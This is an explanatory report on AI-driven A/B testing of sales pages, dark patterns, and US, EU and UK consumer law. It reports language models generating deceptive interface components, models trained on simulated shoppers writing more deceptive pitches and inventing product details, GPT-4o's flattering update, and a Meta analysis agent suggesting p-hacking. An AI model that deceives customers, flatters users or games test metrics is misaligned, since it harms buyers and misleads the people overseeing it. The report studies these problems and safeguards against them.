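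A better prompt may reduce the problem without solving it. In a second study, two of the models produced 216 more components under three new instructions. With nothing added to the prompt, 54.2% of components of the same types had been deceptive. The share was 48.6% when the models were told to avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns, 45.8% when they were given a list of six things to avoid, and 38.9% when they were given a list of 12 human values, such as informed consent and privacy.

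The differences were not statistically significant. With the list of values, Gemini produced 11 deceptive components out of 36, down from 22, while DeepSeek's count stayed at 17. A company that relied on the best of these prompts would still have had to fix about four components in ten. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

### Training a model on what sells

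The models in that study had no feedback from customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a model learns from buyers' choices. They used two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and product descriptions of Amazon electronics. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated shoppers each chose the one they would buy from. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches most shoppers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the shoppers' comments.

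Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played the shoppers. To measure deception, GPT-4o classified each pitch by whether it involved conduct likely to count as unfair or deceptive under consumer law. Human annotators agreed with its classification on 18 of 20 pitches.

El and Zou summarise the result as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods.

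| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches before training | Deceptive pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The "6.3%" means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests instead of half, not that it sold 6.3% more products. The 14.0% is the relative increase in deceptive pitches, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more across the 1,024 products in the test. This increase is smaller than the variation in the judge's answers, since three runs on the untrained model gave between 1.76% and 2.54%.

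The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. Deception rose in all eight comparisons across the two sets of shoppers. The largest absolute increase was from 2.44% to 3.58%. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more contests, which suggests that deception does not always help a pitch win.

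One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention, despite instructions to stay true to the description. A simulated shopper never receives the case, so it cannot return it or leave a bad review. Like a conversion rate, the training therefore did not account for what happens after a purchase.

El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This confirms that the pitches became more appealing, but the comparison did not test whether people noticed false claims or would have regretted buying the product.

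Companies cannot count on a model's supplier to prevent this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected their election task as unsafe but accepted the sales task.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A similar problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

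OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its launch process and decided to trust the users' response.

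The update reached users on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, flattery raises the score in both training and the test. More users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. The same problem arises when a company trains a model to write pages that convert and then judges those pages by their conversion rate.

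OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for flattery and give more weight to hands-on testing by experts.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

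The first change matters most, because it lets OpenAI stop a launch over a concern that nobody has yet measured. But OpenAI could already have delayed the April update and chose not to. Expert testers will have some doubts about almost every version, so the company still has to decide which doubts are serious enough to outweigh a good test result.

### How Kuaishou's A/B Agent works

At OpenAI, people decided what to test and what to launch. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that also sells goods through its app, has given more of this work to software. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tunes the strategies for recommending products. A company could organise tests of sales pages in the same way, although this system does not design pages.

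The system works through a cycle:

1. It breaks the records of past experiments into short entries, each describing one strategy, its settings, its results and its risks. It files these by business area, scenario, stage of the recommendation process and goal.
2. When someone requests an improvement, it retrieves the most relevant entries and uses them to write a new strategy.
3. Five AI judges score the strategy for correctness, evidence, completeness, feasibility and novelty. The system also gives it a separate overall score.
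4. It discards strategies that contradict past evidence or break critical constraints, however well they score. The best remaining strategy goes forward.
5. Automatic rules and human experts check it for risks to the system. The experts can stop a strategy, but they do not edit it or judge its benefits.
6. The strategy runs in an A/B test on 10% of traffic, against a control group of the same size.
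7. The system compares the result with related experiments, then adjusts the strategy or looks for a different one. It adds the result to its records and starts again.

In one trial, the system tested five strategies in eight days. The fifth raised the value of goods sold by 4.829%, with a confidence interval from 2.38% to 7.27%. Human experts had spent 14 days and ten rounds of tuning on the same task and raised the value by 2.679%, with an interval from −0.22% to 5.58%. The system was faster, but the evidence that it found a better strategy is weaker. If these are 95% intervals and the two tests were independent, the difference between the results has a z-score of only about 1.1. The 4.829% is also the best of five results, so it probably includes some luck.

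The number of orders rose by only about 1%, so most of the extra sales came from people spending more per order. The system may have shown them things they liked better, or more expensive things. The guardrail metrics do not show which, because they covered viewing time, sales through live streams, and sales and orders across the platform, but not returns or complaints.

### Penalties and fixed limits

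A/B Agent uses a formula to weigh the gains from each tested strategy against any damage to the guardrail metrics:

U = Σ wⱼ ρⱼ Δⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −ρₖ Δₖ)

The first sum covers the main metrics, and the second covers the guardrails. Δ is the measured change in a metric, w is the metric's weight, and ρ is the system's confidence in the change, from 0 to 1. The "max" means only losses on guardrails count, so an improvement in one guardrail cannot cancel a loss in another. The penalty factor λ sets how heavily those losses count.

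Suppose λ is 2, all the weights are 1 and the system is fully confident in its measurements. A strategy that raises sales by 4% and worsens a guardrail by 1.5% scores 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If the company accepts any positive score, the strategy passes. Under a fixed limit of 0.5% on guardrail losses, it would fail however much it raised sales.

Applying the same illustrative settings to three of Kuaishou's measured results shows how the two rules can disagree:

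| Strategy | Change in sales | Total guardrail losses | Largest single loss | Score | Fixed limit of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' final strategy | +2.68% | 0.73% | 0.64% | +1.22 | Rejected |
| Agent's second strategy | +2.57% | 1.37% | 1.14% | −0.17 | Rejected |
| Agent's fifth strategy | +4.83% | None | None | +4.83 | Accepted |

Jiang and colleagues say that the fifth strategy improved every guardrail, but all four confidence intervals include small losses. The largest loss in any interval is 0.43%, so the strategy would meet the 0.5% limit on each metric even if the true effects were at the worst ends of the intervals.

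A penalty makes sense when the gain and the loss are of the same kind. If a new strategy moves some sales from live streams to ordinary videos, Kuaishou may reasonably care only about the total. A penalty makes less sense when the company gains and customers lose. With λ at 2, a 10% rise in sales would justify any guardrail loss below 5%. On a subscription page, the most misleading variants may also bring in the most sign-ups, so their gains would be the most likely to outweigh the penalty.

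The confidence weight can make this worse. If the system assigns only 50% confidence to the 1.5% loss because the guardrail is noisy, the loss counts as 0.75% and the strategy's score rises from +1 to +2.5. Measuring harm poorly therefore reduces the penalty for it, much as a small sample helps a harmful variant pass a "no significant harm" rule. A more cautious formula would use the largest plausible loss.

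Besides the penalty, Jiang and colleagues' system treats guardrails as hard constraints when it filters strategies. But it applies this filter before the test, when it can only predict a strategy's effects. The agent's second strategy passed the filter, and all four guardrail metrics then fell in the test, although each fall could have been due to chance.

*AgentX* describes another Kuaishou system, which combines the two approaches differently. The system blocks severe damage and refers moderate damage to people, who can make an exception if the gain is large enough. Human review is better than automatically trading damage against gains. However, a reviewer of sales pages should be more suspicious of a very large gain, not more lenient, because honest changes rarely produce one.

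Both systems also keep records of what worked. In two of the three parts of the app that Jiang and colleagues studied, about half of the agent's proposals drew on strategies from another part. If a misleading design passed its test, a system like this could reuse it across a whole site. When a company withdraws a design because it misled people, it should also remove the design from the agent's records of successful strategies, or mark it there as prohibited.

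### An agent at Meta that suggested p-hacking

Even with a sensible rule, someone can search the results until a variant appears to pass. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps employees retrieve and check their experiment results. The agent chooses which analyses to run, and people decide what to launch. Ordinary software calculates every number, so the language model cannot invent a conversion rate.

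Despite this, the agent recommended p-hacking in a number of sessions, such as removing the days on which a variant had done badly. Some employees asked for this kind of help. One asked whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the result was significant. Another noticed that the result would be significant without a certain date, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it.

If a variant has no effect and an employee checks each of four weeks separately at the 5% level, there is a 19% chance that at least one week looks significant. Checking three independent metrics in each week raises the chance to 46%. An analyst might once have needed a day to produce those 12 comparisons, which discouraged people from asking for them, but an AI agent can produce each one in seconds.

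Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or periods, data removed after someone has seen the results, and tests extended because of an early result. Employees may still explore the data freely to find a fault, but launch decisions should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration the team fixed before the experiment.

The audits are sensible, but they happen after the agent has given its advice. They also cover only sessions with the agent, so an employee could download the data and search it elsewhere. A stronger safeguard would be for the launch system to calculate the official result, using the criteria the team registered at the start. An employee who found a week with favourable results could not then use it to pass the test.

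The rule about fixed criteria has to cover guardrails as well as success metrics, since people can use the same searches to excuse a failed guardrail.

### Approved claims and components

The most direct protection against invented claims is to limit what the software can put on a page. For the subscription page, a company could make the language model choose from a list of checked sentences, button labels and layouts. With that limit, the model could not have added the silicone watch case. The company could also fix the price and renewal notice beside the final button, in a set size and colour, so that no variant can move or shrink it.

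The software has to enforce this limit, because an agent may not follow instructions in its prompt. *AgentX* describes an approved list of settings that its agents can change. Over three weeks, the system rejected 268 of the agents' 374 ideas before anyone wrote code for them. About 20 of those broke a hard constraint, went outside the approved list or needed something the system could not do. Most of the others failed for practical reasons, such as another experiment already using the same setting.

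A page made of approved parts can still mislead. "Free for 30 days" and "Cancel any time" may both be true, but a page that repeats them in large type can distract people from the price. Ten headlines, ten descriptions, ten button labels and ten layouts make 10,000 pages, so a reviewer can approve all 40 parts without seeing most of the pages. The company still needs to run a comprehension test on each page before the software shows it to many people.

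Using an approved list also loses some of the benefit of a language model, which might have written a clearer explanation than anything on the list. One compromise is to let the model propose new sentences and have a person check each one before adding it to the list.

### Safety-constrained bandits

A safety-constrained bandit controls what the software does with a page, whereas approved lists control what the page contains. *Gated Decoupled Compositional Bandits* (2026) explains that some of these algorithms apply hard limits to individual actions. A limit could, for example, stop the software from showing a page with a countdown to someone who is trying to cancel. This works well for rules that a company can state in advance, but a limit on refunds is harder to enforce because nobody knows a new page's refund rate until people have used it.

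A conservative bandit deals with this uncertainty by limiting how much the company can lose while it experiments. The company chooses a baseline, such as the existing page, and a tolerance α. The software's total score must always be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have scored by then. If α is 0.05, the software can try new pages only while its total is at least 95% of the baseline's.

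*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) tests this idea on algorithms that learn from comparisons between two options. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, one ordinary algorithm learned fastest overall, but its average total fell to 83.9% of the baseline's and stayed below the limit for roughly the first 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below the limit. Being conservative reduced performance most when the limit was tight or there were many options. With a looser limit, one of the conservative algorithms did at least as well as its ordinary version. The settings that performed well fell outside the mathematical theory, so the results do not guarantee that the limit will hold beyond these simulations.

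If a bandit choosing between versions of a sales page is scored on sign-ups, it might not try a clearer page, because the first results would show fewer sign-ups. A score that penalises unintended sign-ups would avoid this, but their number isn't known until weeks after the bandit has chosen its next page.

A limit on the total also lets the bandit offset later bad results with earlier good ones. Suppose the baseline scores 1 point per visitor and a better page scores 1.05. After 1,000 visitors to the better page, the total is 1,050 points. With α at 0.05, the bandit could then show a page that scores zero to 105 people without breaking the limit. This may be acceptable when the points are sales, because the company can make up for a bad day with a good one. But the 105 people don't benefit from the earlier visitors' good experience, so a company should also limit the harm that any one page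 can do.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Registering the metrics and length of a test in advance prevents people from choosing them after seeing the results, but it does not make the metrics good. OpenAI could have set its criteria for the GPT-4o update months earlier and still launched a model that flattered people.

Fixed criteria also let through some chance results when software runs many tests. Of the 374 ideas at Kuaishou, 100 reached a live test and ten qualified for launch. If about 90 of the 100 had no real effect, about two of them would look like improvements by chance at a 5% significance level. The system also required a minimum effect and acceptable results on guardrail metrics, which should have removed some of these. Repeating the test on each qualifying idea would remove most of the rest.

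The agents at Kuaishou can also decide to extend a test instead of keeping or discarding the change. This is reasonable if the conditions for extending a test are fixed beforehand and the analysis corrects for the extra look at the data. Otherwise, extending a test is one of the practices that Meta's audits are meant to find.

### Human launch decisions

A person who makes the final decision can notice problems that no metric covers. *AURA* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that diagnose faults in a company's recommendation software and suggest changes to the code. The agents can read the company's data but not alter it, and they write code only in an isolated copy. A named person is responsible for every change that goes live, and engineers can dismiss any suggestion. The engineers came to trust the findings because they could check them. They needed to, because the system had exaggerated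 how serious some problems were after a language model guessed the number of user sessions.

Making one person responsible for a page makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked it, but this does not help if that person is not allowed to consider harm to users. At Kuaishou, the experts who review A/B Agent's strategies look only for risks to the system, so a technically safe strategy that was bad for shoppers could pass. For a sales page, the person responsible should see the page itself, the comprehension test results and the refund figures, as well as the agent's summary.

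Reviewers also have limited time. *AgentX* reports that each of its three AI workers ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for a human engineer. In total, 100 ideas reached a live test, or about 33 a week. If each were a sales page that needed two hours of careful review, the reviews would take about 67 hours a week, or nearly two full-time jobs. A company that adds agents without adding reviewers will end up with people approving pages they have barely read. If its reviewers can properly check ten pages a week, it should test no more than ten new ones, even if the software could test many more.

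## Complying with consumer law and keeping test records

A company is legally responsible for a page that misleads its customers, even if software picked the page and no employee noticed the problem. Under the main rules in the United States and Europe, liability depends on how a design is likely to affect people. What the company knew mostly affects the penalties, and its test records are often the best evidence of what it knew.

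### Effect, knowledge and intent

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main American consumer protection law, prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A design is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that harm. Neither definition requires intent, so a shop that relabels a button "reserve and continue" can break this law without meaning to.

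The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), the main law in the Amazon case, adds three duties for automatically renewing subscriptions. The company must clearly disclose the important terms before it takes billing details, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A company can fail at any of these by accident, but to win a civil penalty, the FTC has to show that the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that it was breaking the law.

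| Rule | What the authority must show about the design | What it must show about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | Likely to mislead reasonable people about something important | Nothing |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Likely to cause substantial, unavoidable harm that outweighs the benefits | Nothing |
| ROSCA, violation | Late or unclear terms, no informed consent, or no simple way to cancel | Nothing |
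| ROSCA, civil penalty | The same | The company knew or should have known |
| EU directive on unfair practices | Likely to distort an average consumer's decision | Nothing |

The FTC says its settlement with Amazon is only the third ROSCA case in which it has obtained a civil penalty. Its announcement quotes Amazon staff who called the business of driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". Remarks like these help to prove that a company knew a page was unclear, although they aren't needed to prove that it was unclear.

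California's privacy regulations define a dark pattern by its effect on people's choices. If a company did not intend that effect but learned of it and left the design in place, the design may still count as a dark pattern. Choosing not to find out about the effect can also count against the company.

In the EU, the main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, a law firm's guide, explains that the directive's articles on misleading and aggressive practices already apply to dark patterns. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions for valid consent to data collection, so a misleading cookie banner can break both laws.

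### Why automated optimisation makes intent hard to prove

Law professor Lauren Willis argues in *Deception by Design* (2020) that automated testing makes deception harder to prove by the usual means. Investigators have traditionally looked for an email or sales script in which somebody planned to mislead customers. Software that selects designs by profit can adopt a deceptive page without leaving such evidence.

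Software that adjusts a page to each visitor also weakens other evidence. In an ordinary case, a judge can look at an advert and decide whether it is misleading. When the page varies by visitor, there may be no single version to examine, and the one that misled a customer may be gone by the time she complains. Customers also find it harder to sue together, because they may have seen different things.

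Willis proposes making companies responsible for showing that their customers understand what they are buying. Companies would have to test this, much as they already test whether a page leads to sales. The European Consumer Organisation's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published before the EU's latest proposal, makes a similar recommendation. It would make fairness "by design and by default" part of the professional care that companies owe their customers.

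Since deception does not legally require intent, Willis's argument is mostly about evidence and penalties. Automated systems also create some evidence that older sales methods, such as a spoken pitch, did not, because an optimiser can log every page it showed and how many people bought. People at the company chose what the optimiser should maximise. If they set it to raise sign-ups, saw refund requests double and left it running, an investigator has a good argument that they knew the page was misleading, even though none of them wrote it.

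Willis's proposal would be expensive for highly personalised sites, because a company would have to test people's understanding of every version. The company would probably have to limit how many versions the software could show, which Willis might see as an advantage.

### The "click to cancel" rule

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a rule requiring sellers to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up, and prohibiting false statements about any important fact when selling one. A federal appeals court overturned the whole rule in July 2025, days before its main requirements were due to take effect.

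The appeals court objected to the FTC's procedure and did not rule that requiring easy cancellation was excessive. The FTC has to publish a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits when it proposes a rule that will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. It first estimated that this rule would fall below that threshold, and it did not publish the analysis after a judge at the agency found otherwise.

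Consumer groups then petitioned the FTC to try again, and in December 2025 it invited comments on their petition. A new rule has to go through the full procedure, which took five years last time. Meanwhile ROSCA still requires a simple way to cancel, though without the rule companies have less certainty about what "simple" means. The FTC used ROSCA against Amazon after the court's decision, and several states have stricter laws.

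A narrower rule, still in force, has since May 2025 required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term accommodation in the United States to include mandatory fees in the prices they advertise. A ticket site there could no longer lawfully repeat StubHub's 2015 test, in which some buyers saw the fees only at checkout.

### What Credit Karma had to keep

According to the FTC, its order against Credit Karma requires the company to preserve records of any market, behavioural or psychological research and any testing on users. The order names A/B and multivariate tests, tests of wording, surveys, focus groups, interviews, analyses of clicks, eye and mouse tracking, heat maps and recordings of people's sessions.

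The duty applies only to Credit Karma. Breaking a final FTC order is itself illegal, and at the time carried a civil penalty of up to $46,517 per violation. If Credit Karma makes misleading offers again, investigators can ask for the tests behind them, and missing records would be a separate violation.

Most American companies have no general duty to keep records of A/B tests. But they must preserve relevant documents once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation, and a court can penalise a company that loses or destroys them. A testing platform may automatically delete old results before that duty begins.

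### How test records can count for or against a company

A test can help investigators establish that a claim mattered to customers, which the FTC has to show in a deception case. If "pre-approved" attracts more clicks than "excellent odds", people evidently cared about the difference. The test also shows what the company knew about the phrase's effect.

Finally, investigators can use a test to estimate the harm. In the subscription example, page B brought in 210 more unintended sign-ups than page A per 70,000 visitors. If the company showed page B to all of its roughly 3.64 million visitors a year, it would gain about 10,900 extra unintended subscribers annually. At $30 each, those subscribers would lose a total of roughly $330,000.

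A higher conversion rate does not prove that a company deceived its customers, and survey, refund and usage data might explain the increase. A company that deletes those data but keeps the conversion figures is left with the part of the record that looks worst.

Records can also support a defence. If a customer complains that a page hid its renewal terms, the company could produce a dated comprehension test in which 90% of people stated the price and renewal date correctly, along with records showing that refund requests did not rise after launch. This would be much stronger evidence than a designer's recollection that the page seemed clear, but it would not settle the case, because the other 10% might still be a large group. If a page did mislead people, the records can show how quickly the company withdrew it and which customers need refunds.

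A company can break most of the rules without knowing that it is causing harm, and refund requests and support calls leave records even if it never measures the harm. Not measuring therefore gives limited protection, although some managers may think it safer because it leaves no report for the company to ignore. The worst position is to measure and record the harm but keep the page, as Amazon did.

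### A bill to require consent to experiments

The DETOUR Act (Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act) would have regulated the experiments themselves. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced it in 2019. It would have applied to online services with more than 100 million users and prohibited interfaces whose purpose or substantial effect was to undermine people's choices.

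The bill would also have prohibited those services from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent. The services would have had to tell users regularly about the experiments and set up independent boards to review them. Warner and Fischer reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but neither house of Congress passed it.

The consent requirement might have covered many harmless tests of buttons and layouts, depending on how the FTC interpreted "behavioural". It would also have made test results less reliable, because people who agree to take part may differ from those who do not. A company could have avoided the requirement by releasing a new page to everyone without a test. The bill's ban on manipulative interfaces was more useful, because it applied whether or not a company ran an experiment.

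### The gap in Europe's Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. This ban on dark patterns has two large exceptions.

The DSA's ban covers only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks. The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that the DSA leaves out other widely used digital services. For example, a newspaper selling subscriptions on its own website is not normally a platform. The ban also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR already covers. The directive covers most selling to consumers and the GDPR covers consent to data collection, so the ban applies to little on the pages that companies test most heavily.

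### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed to close this gap on November 11, 2026. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on a text before the proposal can become law.

Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA but applies to every business with an online interface. The word "likely" makes this another rule about effects, so an A/B test in which fewer people understood the price would be good evidence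 of a breach, regardless of whether a person or software wrote the page.

An annex lists ten practices that would be illegal in all circumstances. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups as examples. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) adds fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. An authority would not need to show that a listed practice had misled anyone. Companies should remove these practices before a test starts, because showing a prohibited design to even 1% of visitors would break the rule. The European Commission could add practices to the list without new legislation, so companies would need to update their lists of permitted designs.

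Article 17 of the proposal would also let users switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Examples include autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for using an app every day. A company whose own tests show that autoplay keeps people watching long after they meant to stop would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this.

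According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that the rules on unfair practices protect. Tests that aim to increase viewing time could therefore fall under those rules even when nobody buys anything.

For the largest cross-border cases, the European Commission would gain the power to investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. According to the blog, the Commission's new powers are the main reason for replacing the directive, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

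Its impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of losses to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. This is more than the €10.3 billion that manipulative marketing costs consumers annually, according to the European Commission figures in TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (2026), so the two estimates presumably cover different practices and kinds of loss. Neither measures the law's actual effect, which would depend heavily on enforcement.

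According to the blog, the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which the post describes as a short time to redesign so many websites. Science Media Center's *Digitalregeln* (2026) gives 2030 as the latest date for the whole law to be binding.

### Access to test data

The European Commission's memorandum on the proposal lists new rules on dark patterns, influencer marketing, addictive design, prices and contracts, among other subjects. The list does not include a duty to keep records of A/B tests or hand them over. Authorities would have to rely on their general powers to demand documents. In cross-border cases, national consumer authorities in the EU already have access to any relevant data, in whatever form a company stores it.

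Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can require the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to explain the design and testing of their algorithms. A medium-sized subscription site has no equivalent duty. An authority can ask for its test records, but will get them only if it knows to ask and the company has kept them.

The GDPR comes closest to imposing a general duty to keep records of what people saw. A company that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. If the company was testing four cookie banners, it needs to know which one the person saw, because some may not have offered a clear way to refuse.

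### What critics and businesses think

Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the blacklist but thinks the off switch leaves too much work to users. The European Commission considered requiring addictive features to be off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and users' experience. She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. These respondents already wanted new rules, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public prefers.

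Her objection is still a good one, because many people never change a default. A company could also test several positions for the switch and keep the one that the fewest people find. Article 29 would prohibit interface designs that undermine compliance with the new rules, so the records of such a test could be damaging.

The proposal also has a gap for cheap trials. Under one of its rules, a free trial becomes a paid contract only if the customer confirms it at the end. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, told the Science Media Center that he liked this rule. But it does not apply if the trial costs a symbolic amount, such as €1. The newspaper that Miller and colleagues studied could have kept automatic renewal by charging €0.99 for every trial.

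Sibony and colleagues would let the European Commission update the blacklist's offline practices as well as its digital ones. BEUC supports the proposal. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, it cites a 2022 study for the Commission that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. The finding also shows how little the existing directive has deterred dark patterns, although the study's definition probably included some mild designs.

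Businesses mostly object to overlap and cost. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, objects to the overlap in Peters (2026), *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), small firms' representatives warn of legal uncertainty and compliance costs, while retailers' associations want better enforcement and rules aimed at genuine gaps. In *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) warns of disproportionate bureaucracy.

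The complaint about overlap is only partly convincing. Busch thinks the new rules fit well with existing law, and the DSA takes precedence where it conflicts with the draft. The retailers have a better point about enforcement, since many of the blacklisted practices are probably already illegal. But a specific list should make enforcement easier, because an authority can check whether a box was pre-ticked without arguing about how an average consumer would react. The cost to small firms is a concern because a comprehension test costs about the same for a shop with 1,000 customers as for one with ten million.

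### The United Kingdom

In Britain, too, a design's legality depends mainly on its likely effect on an average consumer's decisions, though the law bans some practices outright. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority to decide without going to court whether a company has broken these rules. The authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

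Under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, shops must include unavoidable fees in the first price they show. In November 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority opened its first investigations under its new powers, into eight companies, over pressure selling and fees added late in the purchase. The Act also contains rules on subscription reminders and cancellation, which the government scheduled to begin later than the rest.

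### What to record for each test

A reasonable minimum is to keep these records for five years after the company last uses the design, since that is the usual time limit for seeking civil penalties under US federal law. Most of the records need no personal data. The company can keep the combined results and delete detailed logs sooner, which also helps it comply with the GDPR's limits on storing personal data.

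| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Every version as people saw it, on phones and computers, with dates | The page may have changed long before anyone complains |
| Which version each customer saw when buying or consenting | Helps to prove consent and to find people who need refunds |
| The hypothesis, success measure, guardrails and planned length, dated before the test | Shows whether anyone changed the criteria after seeing the results |
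| The evidence for each factual claim, such as stock counts or the end date of a sale | The company may have to prove that the claim was true |
| Reviews and comprehension tests, including ones the variant failed | Shows whether people understood the offer and what the company did if they did not |
| Results for every metric, including refunds, complaints and non-use | A conversion rate alone cannot show why people signed up |
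| The optimiser's goal, instructions, permitted content and share of visitors sent to each version | Shows what people told the software to do when nobody wrote the page |
| Who made the launch decision, their reasons and any objections | Shows who was responsible and what they knew |
| Later problems, corrections and refunds | Shows how long the harm lasted and how quickly the company acted |
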